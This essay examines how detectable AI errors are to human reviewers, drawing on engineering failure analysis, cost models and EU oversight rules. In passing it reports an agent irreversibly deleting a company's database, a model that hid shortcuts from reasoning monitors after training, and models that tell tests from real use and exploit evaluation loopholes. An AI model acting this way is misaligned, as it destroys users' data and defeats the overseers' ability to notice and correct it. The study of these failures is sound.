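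The figures for deciding first show how much independent judgement there is to protect, but not that deciding first protects it. The unaided raters never saw the AI's answer, and some might have changed their minds if they had. The experts in *EduPanel* did judge first, and they then revised 21% of their ratings in cases where the AI was wrong.

Even if reviewers stick to their first answers, someone has to decide how to resolve their disagreements with the AI. On questions where only one of them was right, the unaided raters were right 45% of the time and Claude 55%, so always siding with the person would produce more errors than always siding with Claude. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the person and the model, across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing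 the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. An employer could send disagreements to a third person, but would have to pay for that on top of paying someone to do the whole task without AI.

Showing a model's confidence takes much less effort. Claude's AUROC of 0.73 is high enough to help a reviewer decide where to look first, but many errors would still come with high confidence. In the conversation about eating disorders, Claude was 95% confident in its wrong answer, although raters didn't see this number.

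Better calibration doesn't necessarily help reviewers find errors. A model that is right on 65% of questions and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. Rescaling the confidence scores in the experiment brought them closer to overall accuracy, but didn't necessarily make them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

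Reviewers can also defer despite having doubts. On a question about an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, all three unaided raters correctly judged the agent's report to be honest. All three raters who were shown candidate answers called it deceptive, even though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

Asking a model the same question several times exposes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has an independent 30% chance of error on each attempt, it will be wrong five times in a row on about 0.2% of questions. But a model that misunderstands the question may give the same wrong answer every time.

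Shi and colleagues found this problem when Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, checked records of AI agents' work for suspicious behaviour. It gave five identical answers on 62% of the items, and agreement between its answers had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. On the unsafe household tasks, Claude gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that people judged correctly. A system that abstained only when its answers disagreed would have answered all 39 wrongly.

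## Measuring detectability and its place in risk assessment

To find out whether a critic model or a better interface helps a particular group of reviewers, someone has to measure how many errors they catch with and without it. For decades, engineers have rated how hard failures are to detect, and AI researchers can learn from their methods and mistakes.

### How engineers treat hidden failures

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Higher ratings are worse, so a 10 for detection means the team has almost no chance of catching the failure in advance. Teams traditionally multiplied the three ratings to get a *risk priority number* and worked first on the failures with the highest numbers.

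Quality Digest (2020) compares two manufacturing faults that both score 240 when their ratings for severity, occurrence and detection are multiplied. The first is rated 10, 8 and 3. The factory catches almost all of these faults before shipping, but any that escape can kill a customer. The second is rated 3, 8 and 10. The factory catches few of these, but the worst they can do is annoy someone.

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) gives a similar pair from the car industry, a safety hazard and a flaw in fit and finish that both score 360. Wheeler argues that multiplying the ratings is meaningless because they are ranks, which put faults in order but don't measure how far apart they are. If a team numbered its ten detection levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, the order would stay the same, but the deadly fault in the earlier pair would score 320 and the annoying one 12,288.

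Wheeler instead proposes writing the ratings as a three-digit code and sorting faults by severity, then occurrence, then detection. A reader objected that this ranks a fault coded 811 above one coded 799, even though the second is nearly as severe, far more common and far harder to catch.

A manual from AIAG (2008), an American car industry group, advised against using the risk priority number as the main measure of risk. In 2019, as a compromise, AIAG and its German counterpart replaced the number with a table that rates each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores as high, medium or low priority for action. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, says the table gives severity the most weight and detection the least.

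Wheeler's objection doesn't apply to the undetected error rate, because error rates and catch rates are proportions. An error rate of 20% is twice as high as one of 10%, so people who can estimate these rates can multiply them, which they couldn't do with ranks alone. Suppose deadly faults and annoying ones are equally common, and 1% of the deadly faults and 90% of the annoying ones escape detection. The deadly faults are then worse overall as long as a death counts for more than 90 annoyances.

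#### Dangerous failures that nobody detects

Standards for automatic safety equipment, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency, classify failures partly by whether they are detected. According to SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), the international standard IEC 61508 calls a failure dangerous if it could stop the equipment from working when needed. The standard separates *dangerous detected* failures, which automatic self-tests reveal, from *dangerous undetected* ones. The share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect is called the *diagnostic coverage*.

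If dangerous failures occur at rate λ and the coverage is C, dangerous undetected failures occur at rate

λ(1 − C),

which has the same form as e(1 − d). These failures stay hidden until technicians test the equipment or an emergency occurs. If technicians test it every T hours, a hidden failure lasts T/2 hours on average, so the chance that the equipment won't work when needed is roughly

λ(1 − C)T/2.

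For example, with two dangerous failures per million hours, 90% coverage and yearly tests, the chance is about 0.09%. With 60% coverage it rises to 0.35%, but monthly tests would bring it down to 0.03%. Similarly, if reviewers often miss a recurring AI error, such as an assistant misreading one type of form, employers can audit frequently to limit how long the error continues.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, also counts failures that staff notice by chance between tests as detected. It points out that staff notice fewer failures on sites with few or no people, so coverage depends on where the equipment is as well as how it works. Vehicle-safety engineers also consider what the driver notices. In Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a fault is latent only if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not notice it within a set time.

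Some failures escape routine tests. If technicians test a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port, they won't discover that its main ports are blocked. SINTEF's method adds a separate allowance for such cases. Tests of AI reviewers have the same weakness if researchers plant errors that differ from those the system makes.

Safe failures can cause problems too. A false alarm that shuts down a plant stops production, and restarting the plant can be hazardous. A model that declines to answer causes a similar problem on a smaller scale, because someone still has to do the work.

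A supplement to the 2019 car-industry handbook covers whether the vehicle or its user notices a failure during use and, in the words of Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, "what happens next". When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, what happened next mattered far more than whether anyone noticed.

### Ways to measure detectability in AI

Researchers have used several measures that are related to detectability but can give different results.

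| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | The share of wrong outputs that reviewers judge correct | Whether reviewers also reject correct outputs |
| Human accuracy on wrong outputs | How often people give the right answer where the model gave a wrong one | People who notice an error but can't correct it |
| Time to detection | How long reviewers take to recognise an error | Errors that nobody finds during the test |
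| Separability by visible features | How well a classifier tells right outputs from wrong ones by signs such as length and tone | Clues that depend on meaning or outside knowledge |

Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong answers. They accept 40 and reject 60, and they give the right answer for 45 of those they reject. The false acceptance rate is 40%, and human accuracy on wrong outputs is 45%. Detectability is at most 60%, and lower if reviewers rejected some answers by guessing or because of a flaw that wasn't there. Asking reviewers to point to the error would help separate the errors they noticed from lucky guesses.

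Time to detection shows how far a result depends on the time limit. Suppose 60% of reviewers catch an error within ten minutes. If they were all searching steadily, as in Lijo's model, 24% would have caught it within three minutes and 94% would catch it within thirty. If instead 60% of them know the subject and usually see the error within about a minute, while the rest would never see it, the catch rate would be 57% after three minutes and still 60% after thirty. More time would raise the catch rate in the first case, but the second would require training or different reviewers.

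Each of these measures requires researchers to know which outputs are wrong, which usually means planting errors or preparing an answer key.

Two independent reviewers can provide a rough estimate of the total number of errors without an answer key. If the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the first found two-thirds of the errors that the second found. This suggests that the first reviewer's 20 errors are also two-thirds of the total, so the document contains about 30 errors and the two reviewers together missed about five. But the method works only if both reviewers had a chance of seeing every error. If the document contains another 20 errors that look right to both of them, neither their lists nor the estimate will change.

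#### An audit of a model on Apple devices

Researchers can measure how well visible features separate wrong answers from right ones without recruiting reviewers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) did this in August 2026 in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, using the small language model that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. They collected 3,019 short answers in which the model stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and 858 of them were right.

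The researchers then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using 15 features visible to users, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

The 95% interval for this result runs from 0.525 to 0.571, which excludes 0.5, so the features carry a little information, although Pandey and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to chance. It is still below the 0.60 that they had set as the minimum for a useful filter. In their data, errors from Google's Gemma were slightly harder to detect than the Apple model's, with an AUROC of 0.54, although they say the Apple model's errors were harder to detect than those of all three similar models. The other two models had AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.64.

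A classifier's failure doesn't prove that people would fail, because the classifier had access only to the answers' surface features, not their meaning. A court decision dated 2087 can be as long, readable and confident as one dated 2017, but any lawyer would reject it. Conversely, a classifier might succeed by using a pattern in sentence length that no reader would notice. The audit is most informative about users who know nothing about the subject and can judge answers only by how they look. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the harm to users would require a study with people.

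About 72% of the confident answers were wrong, so even those users would have good reason to check them all if they knew the error rate. Being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones is more dangerous when a system is right often enough for people to trust it.

#### Finding errors by asking again

Pandey and colleagues got much better results by having the Apple model answer each question five times and withholding the answer if the attempts disagreed too much. On 76 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist, this reduced the share of confident invented answers from 75.0% (57 questions) to 2.6% (two questions).

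Refusing is the right response to a question with a false premise, so the method was almost certain to do well on those questions. On 103 ordinary factual questions, it cut confident wrong answers from 59 to five, but it also withheld 20 of the 44 right answers. With it, the system answered only 28% of the questions. Ignoring the extra battery use and delay, the method is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth at least 0.37 times as much as giving a right one.

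A low separability score applies only to the way reviewers examined the output when it was measured. Reviewers who see five answers to the same question might catch errors they couldn't have spotted from one, unless the model makes the same mistake each time.

### What a caught error costs

Detectability affects the cost of errors only to the extent that catching an error is cheaper than missing it. Let an undetected error cost 100 and a caught one cost c, which includes the repair and any harm done before the catch. System A, with its frequent but obvious errors, lets errors through in 1.0% of outputs and has them caught in 9%. For B, with its rare but plausible errors, the figures are 1.6% and 0.4%. The expected costs per output are

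A: 1 + 0.09c

B: 1.6 + 0.004c.

They are equal when c is 0.6/0.086, or about 7.

| Cost of a caught error (c) | Expected cost, A | Expected cost, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| 7 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 2.80 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 2.00 |

A lawyer who finds a fabricated citation can delete it in minutes but may face sanctions for filing it, so c is probably well below 7. For meeting notes, c could easily be higher. When an agent irreversibly deletes data, c is close to 100, and A does five times as much harm as B.

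With h as the cost of an undetected error, the general formula is

e[c + (1 − d)(h − c)].

Reducing the error rate e by 10% reduces the total by 10% if the remaining errors are just as easy to catch. Cutting by 10% the share of errors that pass review reduces the total by less, unless caught errors cost nothing. With c at 5, it would cut A's costs by 6.6% and B's by 9.4%. Better detection is therefore most valuable for a system like B, whose costs come mainly from uncaught errors.

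Uncertainty about catch rates can matter as much as c. If reviewers catch 82% of A's errors and 31% of B's, the rates *Bias in the Loop* reports for simple errors and the hardest ones, B has the lower expected loss whatever the value of c. Estimating these rates precisely also takes a large sample of errors. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 errors in a test, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, and A's undetected error rate from 0.6% to 1.7%. Collecting 100 natural errors would take about 1,000 outputs from A and 5,000 from B, because B makes errors less often.

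### Objections to measuring it

#### Scores depend on the reviewer

A catch rate measured in one workplace may not apply in another. In Lijo's model, reviewers catch half of B's errors if they have 15.5 minutes per output, but only 20% if they have five. A hospital that knew only the first figure and gave its doctors five minutes would badly underestimate its risk.

Engineers have the same difficulty with coverage and handle it by stating the conditions. Researchers can report who the reviewers were, how long they had, what tools they could use and how many outputs were wrong. Buyers comparing systems also need to know whether the ranking changes with the reviewers. If lawyers, paralegals and clients all catch more of one system's errors than another's, the comparison probably holds in a new law firm even if the exact rates don't. But if lawyers catch more of one system's errors and clients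 catch more of the other's, no single ranking applies to both groups.

#### The size of an error may matter more

Perhaps risk assessments should consider how large errors are before asking how visible they are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (June 2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues argue for measuring the size of errors. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and had it write 20 programs. Each program had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets. The competition's organisers had created the data, so they knew the true effects.

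Three programs failed to run. Eight did about as well as the middling entries from human experts. But five had extreme root mean square errors (a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight), between 3 and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome. For comparison, statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. The human experts' entries varied far less.

A test that only marks answers right or wrong scores an estimate that is slightly off the same as one that is off by billions. Perrett and colleagues therefore want tests to measure how large errors are and how much results vary when a model repeats a task. Their study covers one task and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but their argument doesn't depend on how often current models fail this way.

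The programs also show that an error's size and visibility aren't independent. The three programs that didn't run contained obvious errors. The extreme errors came from conceptual mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly, that a reviewer could easily miss in the code. Any statistician who saw an estimated effect of a billion standard deviations would find it absurd. But a reviewer who looked at only a few results might not see it, since one wild estimate among 7,700 is enough to produce a huge average error.

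Smaller errors could be harder to catch. Nearly all the programs that ran understated their uncertainty, so their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Someone looking at a single interval can't tell this without knowing the true effect. Measuring the size of such errors would show how much damage they do, but an employer would still need a catch rate to know how much of that damage review prevents.

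#### People can game the measure

If developers are rewarded for detectability alone, they could improve a system's score by adding obvious errors. Suppose that B, which makes 20 errors per 1,000 outputs, starts to make 50 more, all obvious, and reviewers catch 90% of the new ones. Its average detectability rises from 20% to 70%, but its undetected error rate also rises, from 1.6% to 2.1%.

The undetected error rate is a better target because a model can't improve it by making more errors. But developers can still lower the measured rate without lowering the true one. If the people who prepare the answer key miss the same plausible errors as the reviewers, those errors aren't counted, and a model can score well by making them. The dispute over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people concerns a similar incentive.

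Measures that rely on visible warning signs are especially easy to spoil. In October 2026 Google described a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but took more shortcuts without mentioning them. A developer who trained a model to hedge whenever it was wrong might likewise get a model that hedges in ways that score well on the classifier.

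Ordinary optimism can also distort the results. SINTEF reports that equipment manufacturers have claimed failure rates a tenth or less of those seen in operation, partly because they overestimated diagnostic coverage. AI tests have an additional problem because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues.

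Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of training and letting outsiders run them. Employers can also compare test results with errors that customers, auditors or opposing lawyers discover later. These people won't find every error, but a system that does well in tests and then draws many complaints probably has errors that the tests missed.

### What rules and frameworks ask for

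The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make human review possible but doesn't require them to measure how well it works. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

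Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight obligations themselves are unchanged for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include hiring. According to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for those uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety laws from 2 August 2028.

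Technical standards could eventually specify how companies should test oversight. Under the Act, companies are presumed to comply with its requirements if they follow the relevant *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. By October 2026 those bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Detectability can affect that probability, since review makes harm less likely if it catches errors in time. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that institutions should be able to respond to risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood. They report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, but most risk management efforts remained voluntary. By contrast, VDA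 QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains that industry standards require car suppliers' contracts with customers to include technical risk analyses.

#### What reviewing an agent takes

Meeting a requirement for human oversight is harder when the system acts by itself over many steps. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, argue that reviewers need four things:

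- knowledge of what the agent can and can't do
- a clear enough view of its actions
- control over what it may do
- the ability to intervene in time

Developers often focus on ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

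People can oversee an agent by setting limits and giving guidance before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing the work afterwards. Each can take a lot of time. In one study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The messages came to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading at an ordinary pace.

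Passi and Singh observed the same problem in a biology laboratory that tests agents on data about fruit flies. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could check a graph to see whether the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. But one programming language numbers the first frame of a video 0 and another numbers it 1. If an agent mixes them up, it attaches every label to the wrong frame, and the graph still looks plausible. For a leg that stays down for ten frames and up for five, this error makes two labels in every 15 wrong.

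A different agent was supposed to calculate an average speed for each fly and then average those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. A test of detectability that checks only final answers would count this output as correct, although the same method could give a badly wrong answer with another fly.

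Passi and Singh want developers to make such errors easier to find by letting users click on part of an output and see the steps that produced it. They also want employers to give reviewers enough time, training and authority, and to secure access to the relevant records before adopting an agent. Their fieldwork illustrates why these conditions matter, but it doesn't measure how much each would increase the share of errors that reviewers catch.

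### Where detectability belongs in a risk assessment

Risk assessments could rate detectability separately, alongside frequency and severity. People would then have to measure it, and a hospital could see that a system's rare errors were almost invisible, which a low error rate in the sales material would not show. But a separate rating can mislead anyone who uses it to rank systems. B's errors are much harder to see than A's, yet B is cheaper when c is above 7. A misplaced comma that nobody notices would also get the worst detectability rating, even though it harms no one.

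Treating detectability as a modifier of frequency and severity avoids this problem. The cost formula gives hidden errors more weight only when missing them costs more than catching them. However, a single average catch rate can hide a link between severity and detectability. Suppose a system makes 90 errors that cost 1 each and ten that cost 1,000 each, and reviewers miss ten of the 100. If they miss both kinds at the same rate, the missed errors cost 1,009. If they miss all ten severe errors, the missed errors cost 10,000. The error rate, average catch rate and average severity are the same in both cases, so the assessment needs a separate catch rate for each level of severity.

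Finally, detectability could be a property of the whole review process. This view best fits the evidence that catch rates change with the people, the time limit and the interface. It also encourages employers to fix the process, for instance by delaying deletions, when the model can't be changed. But it can obscure who is responsible. SINTEF notes that manufacturers' reliability figures often leave out failures that the manufacturers blame on operation. An AI developer could similarly blame missed errors on careless reviewers, while the employer blamed the model.

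An assessment can combine the last two options by adjusting the estimated harm for catch rates measured in the process where people will rely on them. Developers would publish results for each level of severity and describe the reviewers and the time they had. These results would help buyers choose a system but wouldn't replace a local test. An employer could run a local test by mixing 100 known errors and several hundred correct outputs into ordinary work over a few months, as long as someone removed any uncaught errors before anyone acted on them.
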